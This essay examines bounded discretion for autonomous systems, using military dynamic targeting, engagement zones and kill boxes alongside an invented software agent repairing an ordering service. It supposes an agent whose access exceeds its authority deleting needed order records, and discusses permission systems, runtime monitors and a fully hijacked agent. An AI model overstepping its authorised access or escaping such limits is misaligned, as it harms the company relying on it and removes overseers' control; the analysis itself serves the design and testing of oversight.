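# Bounded discretion for autonomous systems: setting and testing limits on what they may decide alone, in dynamic targeting and beyond

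## Dynamic targeting, replanning and the need for limits

Bounded discretion is the freedom of an autonomous system to make some choices without asking a person, inside limits that a person has set. The question of how much freedom to allow arises whenever a machine must act on events that its owners could not list beforehand, such as when an uncrewed aircraft looks for vehicles that move or a program repairs a company's servers overnight. In both cases, somebody has to decide which choices the machine may make alone, write that decision in a form the machine can follow, and check whether it does.

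Much of the vocabulary comes from the armed forces, which delegated urgent decisions to pilots and junior officers long before software could make them.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

In US military usage, targeting means choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for operations involving several US armed services, divides targeting into two categories.

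Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners already know exist. Staff study each target, check it against the law of war and the commander's guidance, enter it on a list and plan an action against it. They set a time for acting against some targets. For others, which the doctrine calls on-call targets, they plan the action but set no time, because the commander expects to locate them later.

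Dynamic targeting concerns targets of opportunity, which planners did not select for the current cycle. The staff may have known about a target but left it off the day's list, or they may not have expected it at all. Before the 2007 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, deliberate and dynamic targeting were called "planned" and "immediate".

Whether a target is deliberate or dynamic depends on timing and has little to do with what the object is. The same radar truck could be a deliberate target on Monday and a dynamic one on Tuesday, if it turned up somewhere new after the planners had finished. Dynamic targeting normally covers the current 24 hours of operations. The same general intelligence standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less detail about a dynamic target when they strike it. Staff have less time to gather intelligence,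 but they still need enough to meet the operational and legal requirements.

Mobile ballistic missiles are the doctrine's example of a time-sensitive target, one so dangerous or fleeting that the commander will divert aircraft and sensors from other work to attack it. Planners usually know that the missiles exist but not where they are. Only the joint force commander, who heads the whole operation, may place a target in this class.

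The public record has gaps. The services restrict distribution of the detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022). The Pentagon also approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

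### From finding a target to assessing the strike

The targeting cycle has six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of results. Dynamic targeting happens within the fifth phase, when forces carry out their missions, and has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, sensors detect a possible target, and staff decide whether to pursue it at once, pass it to the deliberate planners, keep looking, or discard it, in some cases by adding it to the no-strike list. In the fix step, they turn more sensors on it until they have confirmed what and where it is, and they estimate how long it will stay open to attack. In the track step, they keep it under observation until the effect of the strike is known. If the sensors lose it, the staff will probably have to repeat the fix step, and perhaps the find step.

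Most of the deciding happens in the target step. Staff confirm that the object fits the commander's guidance, that the law of war and the rules of engagement allow an attack, and that no restriction covers it. They estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property, clear other aircraft out of the way, pick a weapon and obtain approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that this step can take a long time. The engage step involves sending the order, making sure that the crew has received and understood it, and striking. Checks on the target's identity continue during this step in case something changes. The assess step gives a first estimate of the damage. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second attack.

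These steps can overlap. When an aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, the find and fix steps may happen almost together, and the target and engage steps may need far less coordination than usual. The aircraft can then carry out the whole sequence alone. This saves time when a crew is in control, but if software is in control, it could end up making every judgement in the sequence unless some are reserved for people.

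### What software does now

Software already does much of the early work. The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Every US regional command was using it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Maven identified possible targets and moved them into a workflow for military leaders to consider (ABC 17 News). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

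The gains seem largest at the start of the sequence. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 5,000 afterwards. All these figures measure staffing and volume, not how often the software was right about what it had found.

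Later steps are beginning to change too. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that would speed up the drafting of options, part of the target step. According to Amoussou, existing doctrine has a human operator start each action, whereas under the unpublished revision, AI would start some steps under human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a different concern, raised by critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, that a person may keep the final decision but lack the time to check what it is based on.

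Progress has been slower aboard the aircraft. Bondar and Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, judge that no country has fielded a drone that handles everything on its own, from navigation to the choice of strike, though they think Russia's V2U comes closest. Software that recognises targets or helps a drone navigate is already routine in Ukraine.

### Autonomous weapons, software agents and replanning

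Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, after somebody switches it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This is the most widely quoted definition. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning barely changed.

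A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person chose. A supervised autonomous weapon falls between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. It picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. People often describe these types as having a human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (supervised) or "out of the loop" (fully autonomous). These categories are American, and the states that have debated such weapons in Geneva since 2014 have not agreed on a definition.

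The American definitions may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. CSIS wants the new text to cover the software that assigns targets to drones as well as the drones, arguing that the decision to strike is increasingly made in that software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest revision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, give a reason for treating autonomous weapons and advisory software separately. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a launcher, the error can lead directly to an attack, whereas the same error in advisory software does harm only if a person acts on it. They concede that the distinction can blur in practice, because a person who relies too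 heavily on the software may merely approve what it recommends.

The definitions are also inadequate for setting limits because they depend on who selects and engages the target, and a machine can do a great deal before that point. It can take another route, wait, search somewhere else or switch to a different sensor. Replanning is the general term for a system changing its own route, timing, methods, targets or goals after the mission has begun. A semi-autonomous aircraft may replan constantly. So may a software agent, a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a command line or a company's database. Most software agents have no connection with weapons, so the directive does not apply to them.

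### Two invented examples

Two examples, both invented, will serve to compare different kinds of limit.

In the first, an armed uncrewed aircraft has 40 minutes to search a 20 km by 20 km area for mobile missile launchers. Its operators believe launchers are in the area but have no current position for any of them, and civilian lorries use the same roads.

In the second, a company's online ordering service fails at three in the morning, and a software agent must restore it. The agent can read logs, restart programs, change settings and access the customer order database. Nobody yet knows why the service failed.

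### Why a fixed plan fails, and why asking every time fails

Suppose the aircraft had to fly a fixed pattern and attack only at positions loaded before take-off. A launcher driving at 30 km/h covers 20 km in 40 minutes, enough to cross the whole search area, so a position that was exact at take-off would soon be useless.

Losing sight of a launcher causes a similar problem. On open ground, the launcher could be anywhere within 1 km of its last known position after two minutes, an area of about 3 square kilometres. After ten minutes the radius is 5 km and the area is nearly 80 square kilometres, a fifth of the search area. Because the area to search grows with the square of the delay, an aircraft that must finish its pattern before turning back will probably not find the launcher again.

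Fixed plans also fail the software agent, though less visibly. A written procedure might tell it to restart the ordering service and, if that did not work, the database. If the real cause were a full disk, the service would fail again after each restart, and the agent would have no steps left to follow. To get any further, it would have to diagnose the fault itself and try something its instructions did not mention. Deleting old files to make room might work, but some of those files might hold the only copy of last month's orders.

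Requiring the machine to ask a person before each change of plan works only while it has a connection, and in war the connection is often the first thing to fail. CSIS describes the link to the operator as the critical weakness of today's drones, because most of them crash or drift off course once jamming, terrain or distance breaks it. The Congressional Research Service identifies operations without reliable communications as the main expected use of autonomous weapons. A rule of always asking also leaves open what the aircraft should do when no answer comes. Someone has to decide before take-off whether it should, for example, circle, fly home or keep searching.

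Even with a working link, permission can arrive too late. If an answer takes ten minutes and the launcher drives under trees in the meantime, the permission applies to a place the launcher has left. More aircraft make the delay worse. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single small attack drone on a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission, and no army could staff hundreds of aircraft at that rate while answering a question from each of them every few minutes. At the company, the link works but the engineer on call is asleep. A software agent may take dozens of small steps in an hour, and an engineer woken to approve each one might as well do the repair alone.

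The Joint Chiefs of Staff faced the same difficulty with human crews. For time-sensitive targets, they advise doing as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible in advance, and making sure that the commander on the scene understands the wider intent and how much risk is acceptable. The first part carries over easily to machines, since people can make decisions in advance for a machine just as they do for a pilot. The second is harder to carry over, because an officer who knows the commander's intent can recognise a situation that the orders failed to foresee, and it is much less safe to count on an aircraft's software to do that. More of the intent therefore has to go into explicit limits.

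Four kinds of limit are in use or under development. An engagement zone is an area in which a weapon may use force, usually only within a set time window and against set types of target. The Department of Defense already requires that weapons engage targets only within the area and time that commanders intend. A geofence is a software boundary that a vehicle must stay inside or outside. Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where, how and against whom military units may use force, and engineers have tried to write some of them as software. A permission system is software that checks each action a software agent proposes and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person.

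## What bounded discretion means

Engagement zones, geofences, coded rules of engagement and permission systems all limit which choices a machine can make. They are easier to compare if we separate four ideas that people lump together in everyday talk of "autonomy."

### Capability, authority, autonomy and discretion

Capability is what a system can do, and authority is what it is allowed to do. A system acts autonomously when no person is involved at the time. Its discretion is the range of choices it can make within its authority.

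The software agent repairing the ordering service has capability, authority, autonomy and discretion in different amounts. If its login opens the whole customer database, it is capable of deleting every order. Its instructions may authorise it only to restart programs and remove old files. If it does this work while the engineer sleeps, it acts autonomously. Its discretion covers whatever the instructions leave open, such as which program to restart first.

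Companies have begun to assess capability and authority separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme at ExxonMobil that rates an AI agent on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for how much autonomy the company allows it. The capability rating caps the autonomy rating. Reviewers then choose the allowed level by asking how much harm the agent could do, whether anyone could undo it and who would answer for it. The scheme borrows from ordinary employment, where someone may be able to do a job alone and still need approval first. It is more worrying when a system's technical access exceeds its authorisation, as with the agent that has the database login. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this gap and points out that a written restriction works only if procedures and technical controls enforce it.

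Autonomy is also partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five versions of one agent that share the same model, tools and computer but differ in how much the user takes part. More autonomy need not mean more discretion. A program that shuts a valve whenever the pressure passes a set value acts without a person but has no choices to make. An aircraft that needs approval for every attack may still have wide discretion over where it searches.

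NATO's definition of autonomy, quoted in *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024), already includes limits, because the system functions without outside intervention but "within parameters established by programming". Schraagen argues that all current autonomous weapons have only bounded autonomy, because people set their tasks, conditions and constraints beforehand. He would rather debate how people set those constraints than whether a particular weapon counts as "autonomous".

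### Dworkin on discretion

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut because it exists only as a space inside a ring of restrictions. Saying how much discretion someone has therefore requires naming the restrictions and the authority behind them. For example, an aircraft might be free to choose any route under its mission orders but have almost no choice under air traffic rules.

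Dworkin distinguished two weak senses of "discretion" from a strong one. Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol. The sergeant has discretion in the first weak sense, because following the order takes judgement about what counts as experience. An official has discretion in the second weak sense if nobody else has the authority to review and reverse the decision. The sergeant would have strong discretion if the order were to take any five soldiers, because that order would set no standard for the choice. Even so, a sergeant who picked five exhausted soldiers would deserve criticism for carelessness, though not for disobedience.

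The same difference matters when testing a machine. A tester can mark the aircraft's route as wrong if its orders are to search the most likely hiding places first, but not if they allow any route, because then even a foolish route complies. Finality matters too. Once the aircraft has released a bomb, no review can reverse the software's decision, even if the orders provide for one.

Dworkin argued that broader legal principles still bind judges when no legal rule settles a case. He was rejecting the view, which he attributed to the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that judges have strong discretion in such cases. An engineer may likewise expect a software agent to be bound by unwritten standards, such as not destroying records that the company needs. Relying on that is risky unless somebody has built the standards into the agent and tested them.

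Some discretion arises by accident. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines the people and programs that judge which of two AI answers is better, and whose judgments are commonly used to train AI models. Where the guiding principles conflict or do not settle the matter, these judges must decide for themselves. In one illustration, a tired user asks for health advice, and the judges must weigh accuracy, referral to an expert and reassurance against each other. The paper found that human judges in two safety datasets often used this freedom arbitrarily. Orders to restore a service quickly and to preserve all data create the same kind of gap if nobody ranks them. Discretion can also be granted deliberately. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects its models, when they work as agents, to fill in the details of vague instructions while carefully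 controlling side effects.

### The admissible set

The space inside the restrictions has a simple mathematical form. Let U be the set of all actions that the system is capable of. Let s be the situation, t the time, and h the history, meaning what the system has done and observed so far. The limits then define a function A that picks out the permitted actions:

A(s, t, h) ⊆ U

The system may take an action without asking only if the action belongs to the admissible set, A(s, t, h). The system has discretion when the set contains several actions; when it contains only one, the system can act alone but has no choice to make. An empty set is a design error, because an aircraft in flight cannot do nothing. Designers should ensure that the set always contains a fallback, such as flying home.

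All three inputs can change the answer. Suppose the aircraft may attack at most two launchers, inside the search area, within 40 minutes. A launcher outside the area is off limits because of s, and a launcher found in minute 41 is off limits because of t. After two attacks, a third launcher is off limits because of h, even if it is inside the area and the 40 minutes have not run out.

An agent's history includes its observations as well as its actions. *Stateful CARS* (2026) applies this to software agents, which may be allowed different next steps after two runs with identical actions but different observations. The Google system in Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, relies on the same idea. If a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in that list. The system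 refuses the same payment if the agent has not yet read the list. On a benchmark of long tasks, such policies ruled out 62–85% of the attacks open to a fully hijacked agent, about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools did.

A monitor that relies only on a system's history cannot enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. One example rule forbids sending messages after reading a file, so the monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. The paper proves that such monitors can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite point. If an aircraft's rule is "report your position eventually", no such point exists, because the aircraft might always report later. If the rule is "report at least every five minutes", a monitor can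 at least tell when the aircraft has broken it.

### Limits on facts and limits on sensed values

The function A(s, t, h) depends on the situation, but the machine has only sensor readings of it. Control theory accounts for this. In *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026), a supervisor is a function from the observed history to a set of allowed events. *Supervisor Synthesis to Thwart Cyber Attack with Bounded Sensor Reading Alterations* (2016) states that histories that look the same to the supervisor must therefore get the same permissions. Suppose two launchers are on similar roads, and a family is sheltering under trees near one of them, out of the camera's view. A commander who knew about the family would forbid that attack and allow the other. The software cannot distinguish the two cases, so its limits must permit both attacks or neither.

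A limit can apply to the facts ("no civilians present") or to what the system senses ("no civilians detected"). Software engineers make a similar distinction. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the world outside the machine, and a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about that world. *From System Requirements to Software Requirements in the Four-Variable Model* (2013) describes a model that separates physical quantities, such as the pressure inside a reactor, from the inputs the software receives.

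A system can obey a limit on sensed values perfectly and still break the limit on facts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the aircraft finds 1,000 launchers, that civilians are close to 200 of them, and that its software fails to detect anyone in 5% of those 200 cases, or 10 times. If the aircraft holds fire when it detects someone and attacks otherwise, it obeys the sensed limit all 1,000 times but endangers civilians 10 times. A test that checked only whether it held fire after detecting someone would give it a perfect score.

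Existing weapons have the same weakness. Close-in weapon systems, the automatic guns that defend warships as a last resort, attack incoming objects whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits set by operators. Schraagen notes that they also destroy friendly targets that meet those criteria. When they do, they are still operating within their limits, because the limits don't distinguish friendly aircraft or missiles from hostile ones.

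People setting limits therefore need to write down both versions and the assumption that connects them. For the aircraft, the assumption might be that its camera finds at least 95% of people in daylight on open ground. This doesn't cover night or woodland, so somebody must decide whether to forbid attacks in those conditions or accept a higher risk.

### Six questions about any limit

The answers to six questions show what a limit does and what it depends on. The table gives these answers for one limit in each of the two invented examples.

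| Question | Aircraft: attack only with no civilians detected within 200 m | Software agent: delete only files that have a backup |
|---|---|---|
| What does it restrict? | Attacking, but not searching or tracking | Deleting, but not reading or restarting |
| Which variables does it need? | The positions of the target and of any people nearby | The contents of each file and its backup |
| Who or what judges them? | Image-recognition software | A script that compares the two copies |
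| What enforces it? | A separate component that can block weapon release | A permission system between the agent and the server |
| What is the fallback? | Hold fire and keep tracking, then fly home | Leave the file alone and wake the engineer |
| When does the permission expire? | After 40 minutes | When the service is running again |

Judging and enforcing need separate answers because either can fail alone. A component that reliably blocks prohibited weapon releases will still allow one if the image-recognition software wrongly reports that the road is empty. The fallback also has to work in the conditions that trigger it, so an aircraft that loses its radio link needs a fallback that doesn't depend on asking a person.

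Designers seem to neglect expiry most, though it can be simple. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an owner lets a software agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the authority lapses automatically. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and permissions over long periods, found that only 72 dealt with authority. The works included mechanisms to grant and check permission, but almost none to withdraw it during operation or let it lapse with age. The danger is that a permission granted for one purpose gradually comes to cover others. An agent that kept its power to delete files after an overnight repair might use it a month later on a different problem.

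### Why anyone grants discretion

Some argue that soldiers have a legal duty to exercise discretion. Economists give a more general reason for allowing it, which is that whoever is on the spot knows things that the person giving the orders does not. The economist Bengt Holmström modelled this in work from 1978 and 1984. In his model, a principal sets limits and an agent, which may be a person or a machine, chooses within them. The agent can see which action is right but has slightly different preferences from the principal. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, Holmström worked out when the best limit is a single range of permitted actions, and showed that this range should widen as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

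In a simple version, the right action is x, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, such as the share of old files the software agent should delete to free space on the full disk. The agent knows x, but the principal does not. The agent prefers x + b because it puts more weight on restoring the service than on keeping files. The principal's loss is the squared difference between the action taken and x.

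With no discretion, the principal must fix one action in advance. The best choice is 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With full discretion, the agent always overshoots by b, so the loss is b². For b = 0.2, this is 0.040, less than half the loss with no discretion.

The principal can do better still by letting the agent choose any action up to a cap, c. When x is below c − b, the agent takes its preferred action and the loss is b². When x is higher, the agent stops at the cap and the loss is (c − x)². Averaging over all values of x gives the expected loss:

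L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3

The slope of this function is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b, the best cap for any b up to 0.5. With that cap, the expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³, or about 0.029 for b = 0.2.

With b = 0.2, the cap is 0.8, and it restrains the agent whenever x is above 0.6. At x = 0.7, the agent would have chosen 0.9 and now chooses 0.8, which halves the error. At x = 1, the cap holds the agent 0.2 too low, but without it the agent would have been 0.2 too high. The capped agent therefore never does worse than the free one. Once b exceeds about 0.29, full discretion is worse than a fixed action, but capped discretion is still better than a fixed action until b reaches 0.5.

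These results assume that the agent perceives x correctly, which real systems often fail to do. If an unbiased agent's readings of x have a root-mean-square error of 0.3 and it acts on them directly, its expected loss is 0.09, slightly worse than fixing the action at 0.5. A cap corrects a tendency to go too far, but it does not correct errors in perception, such as an aircraft's failure to recognise a lorry. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) studies a principal and an agent who want the same things but may hold different beliefs. It proves that the principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she totally trusts the agent. Total trust means, roughly, that whenever she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, she expects the same. Few commanders could trust image-recognition software that far, so it makes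 more sense to delegate particular decisions in conditions where the software has proved reliable.

The model also assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias, b. Laussel and Long (2019) modelled voters setting limits on a politician and found that the permitted range should widen with uncertainty about the situation and narrow with uncertainty about the politician's bias. A new AI model in an unfamiliar setting raises both kinds of uncertainty, so the theory alone does not settle whether its limits should be loose or tight. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, showed that if the principal dislikes large errors strongly enough, a single cap for every agent is best, whatever the mix of biases.

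Finally, b is constant in the model, but an attacker who hijacks a software agent can change its aims completely in the middle of a task. If the attacker always picked the most harmful action between 0 and the cap of 0.8, the expected loss would rise from 0.029 to about 0.46, more than five times the loss with no discretion. The cap that works best for an agent with a small, steady bias gives very little protection against such an attacker. Anyone setting limits for a system that an attacker might reach should also work out the worst harm the limits permit, as Tiffany and colleagues did when they tested their policies against a fully hijacked agent.

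## Engagement zones: limits on area, time, target type and number

An engagement zone limits where a weapon may use force, when and against what, and it may also cap the number of attacks. For the aircraft hunting missile launchers, these limits combine into one condition. It may attack an object only if

q ∈ Z, t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂, c ∈ C and n < N

Here q is the point where the weapon will land, and Z is the zone. The weapon must land at a time t between t₁ and t₂. The object's type, c, must be on the list C, and the number of earlier attacks, n, must be below the cap, N. In the example, Z is the 20 km by 20 km search area, the window from t₁ to t₂ lasts 40 minutes, C contains only mobile missile launchers, and N is two.

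A zone differs from both a weapon's range and a limit on where an aircraft may fly. A missile that can fly 60 km may have permission to strike only inside a 20 km square. The aircraft can cross other land on its way to the zone, so long as it attacks nothing there, and it could release a missile from 10 km outside the zone at a launcher inside it. The order therefore has to make clear that the zone applies to the point of impact, and it should leave a margin for the blast.

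A navigation receiver, a clock and a counter can check the limits on area, time and number. Checking the type of target requires image-recognition software, which makes more mistakes and is easier to deceive. The other limits are useful in large part because they reduce how often the aircraft has to rely on that software.

### Kill boxes

The American armed forces have their own version, the kill box, a three-dimensional block of ground and airspace in which aircraft may attack without coordinating each strike with the headquarters that set it up. A "blue" kill box allows only attacks from the air, while a "purple" one also allows artillery and other fire from the ground.

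*Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the kill box to grids that planners drew over South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s to coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery. Air commanders used kill boxes to attack ground forces and mobile targets in the 1991 Gulf War, according to ALSA (2008), the military centre that writes tactical manuals shared by the services.

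Without a kill box, a pilot who finds an enemy vehicle may have to wait while staff check that no friendly troops are nearby, that no shells will cross the flight path, and that the unit responsible for the ground agrees. With a kill box, staff make these checks once, for the whole block and a stated period, and tell everyone the result. Fillman and DeFore describe this advance coordination as the entire purpose of the kill box.

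The pilot still has to identify the vehicle, follow the rules of engagement and consider the harm to civilians, because a kill box has never made everything inside it a target. If an autonomous weapon replaces the pilot, software must make these judgements, and the coordination behind the box does not make that software more accurate.

For years, the kill box was also missing from software that was supposed to include it. A 2005 manual made it a formal coordination measure, and its writers assumed that the services would add it to their command software. But the software that produced the airspace control order, which sets out how units may use the airspace, still used a 2004 data format that had no code for the kill box. Nobody recognised the mistake until 2020. By then, Fillman and DeFore report, the 2014 and 2018 manuals contained many instructions that the services' digital systems could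 not execute, and troops had invented local workarounds.

In December 2021, the services tested a version compatible with the old format, though staff must still track by hand which kill boxes are open. The resulting manual, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, so the details of how staff now draw a box are not public.

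The same fault would be more dangerous in an autonomous aircraft. A pilot who receives a kill box with an odd shape can question it over the radio, but an autonomous aircraft's software will enforce whatever coordinates it has loaded. Testing therefore needs to cover every step between the commander's map and the aircraft's memory.

### Weapons with a preset search area

Some weapons have operated within a simple engagement zone for decades. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that destroys itself when it attacks, has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Its crew sets a search area before launch. The Harpy flies there, circles for up to several hours, and dives at a radar when it detects one transmitting. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. Tan says the Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

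Britain's Brimstone missile, which aircraft fire at armoured vehicles, searches for a much shorter time. It compares radar reflections with stored descriptions of vehicles. The crew can set the area where the search begins, so that the missile ignores anything on the way, and it destroys itself if it finds no match. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to choose the target, so the Royal Air Force later added laser guidance, which lets a person mark one vehicle.

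Harpy depends heavily on the limit on target type. Much can change in its search area over several hours, but few civilian objects transmit like a military radar. Brimstone depends more on its short flight, during which little can change, because a lorry or a tractor is probably easier to confuse with a tank than with a radar station.

### The Pentagon's rule on area and time

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing, training and procedures to provide "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. The same applies to other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version of the clause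 mentioned only the timeframe.

The clause sets no maximum area or duration, so a zone of 10,000 square kilometres that stayed open for a week could comply if the commander intended it. If the radio link fails, the weapon cannot request input and can only stop. The directive does not apply to mines, which have a fixed place but often no time limit.

If the aircraft's missile takes 30 seconds to reach its target, the aircraft must release it by 39 minutes and 30 seconds to complete the engagement in time. A launcher driving at 30 km/h covers 250 m in those 30 seconds, so the aircraft should also not fire at any launcher within 250 m of the zone's edge unless it can predict with confidence that the launcher will stay inside. This margin covers about 5% of the zone.

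Limits on target type can also weaken over time. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example of a "specific target group" for a semi-autonomous weapon. Tan imagines a swarm of drones sent against a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan finds it unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

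The distances suggest that they should not do so on the original approval alone. A tank moving at the launcher's speed of 30 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres after 20 minutes. A drone searching that area for any tank that fits the description is working in an unapproved engagement zone almost as large as the one in the launcher example. It is no longer attacking a group that a person selected.

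The White House's presidential memorandum of June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11), gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported in late September that the Pentagon had not released the new version. It seems that no public release had followed by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The memorandum also orders an annual review, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

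NSPM-11 gives no instruction about the clause on area and time. It does call for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An aircraft without a radio link would have trouble meeting that definition even in a very small zone. The revised directive may have to settle whether limits set before launch can make up for the lack of a link.

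A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would also extend the directive to mission planning, including AI systems that develop targets or recommend engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This matters for engagement zones because planning software could propose their boundaries. If the software underestimated the civilian traffic in an area, the aircraft could stay inside the zone and still face far more civilians than the commander expected.

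### How area and time change the risk

Since the directive leaves the size of a zone to the commander, it helps to know what a larger zone costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that each square kilometre contains an average of 0.05 civilian vehicles that look like a launcher from the air. The full zone of 400 square kilometres then contains 20 lookalikes, and an aircraft that searches all of it meets each one once. Suppose also that the software mistakes a lookalike for a launcher 1% of the time, and that one mistake does not make another more likely. If p is the error rate, ρ the density of lookalikes and A the area, the chance of at least one wrong match is

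P = 1 − (1 − p)^(ρA) = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

If an aircraft meets 20 lookalikes on each mission, software that correctly rejects 99% of them would make at least one wrong match on about 18% of missions. In half the area, the aircraft would meet 10 lookalikes, and the chance of a wrong match would fall to about 10%.

A commander can also start with an acceptable risk and work out the limits needed to meet it. For a 5% chance of a wrong match, the aircraft could meet only about five lookalikes, which means a zone of roughly 100 square kilometres. To reach 5% with the full zone, the engineers would have to reduce the error rate from 1% to about 0.26%. Shrinking the zone is usually quicker, but it can also exclude launchers. If they are equally likely to be anywhere in the zone, halving it excludes half of them on average.

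Real traffic is uneven, so the commander can sometimes reduce the risk of a wrong match while giving up much less of the search area. Suppose that 12 of the 20 lookalikes are parked at a haulage depot and that the commander cuts 10 square kilometres around it out of the zone. The aircraft then meets eight lookalikes, and the chance of a wrong match is about 8%. That is lower than if the zone were halved, and the aircraft loses only 2.5% of its search area. An enemy who knew about the gap might hide launchers at the depot, but the commander could still send a crewed aircraft to look there.

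Longer missions also add encounters, because traffic moves. If a new lookalike drives into the zone every four minutes and the aircraft meets all of them, a 40-minute search involves 30 encounters instead of 20, and the chance of a wrong match rises to 26%. A four-hour search involves 80 encounters and a 55% chance. A zone that is acceptable for a short search may be far too large for a drone that circles for hours.

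### What a cap on attacks adds

Area and time limits reduce the number of chances to make a mistake, while a cap on the number of attacks limits the damage once mistakes begin. How much the cap helps depends on whether the mistakes are independent.

In practice, they often will not be. The lorries in one region may all be the same model, with a folded crane on the back that looks like a missile. Software that mistook one for a launcher would probably mistake the others too. Fog or a faulty camera could also cause repeated mistakes.

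In an extreme case with the same average error rate, the software makes no mistakes on 99 missions in 100, and on the other it mistakes every lookalike in the zone for a launcher. The table compares this case with one where mistakes are independent, assuming that every wrong match leads to an attack unless the cap prevents it, and that attacks on real launchers do not count towards the cap.

| Limits | Independent: missions with a wrong attack | Independent: wrong attacks per 100 missions | Correlated: missions with a wrong attack | Correlated: wrong attacks per 100 missions |
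|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 square km, no cap | 18% | 20 | 1% | 20 |
| 200 square km, no cap | 10% | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 400 square km, cap of two | 18% | Just under 20 | 1% | 2 |

If the software's mistakes are independent, the cap hardly matters, because the software makes three or more wrong matches on only about one mission in 1,000. If the mistakes are correlated, the aircraft attacks civilian vehicles on far fewer missions, but on a bad mission it attacks 20 of them without a cap and two with one. Halving the area reduces the 20 only to 10 and doesn't change the chance of a bad mission.

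The average error rate is 1% in both cases, so a commander cannot use it to work out which one applies. A low cap is therefore a sensible precaution until someone has ruled out a shared cause of error.

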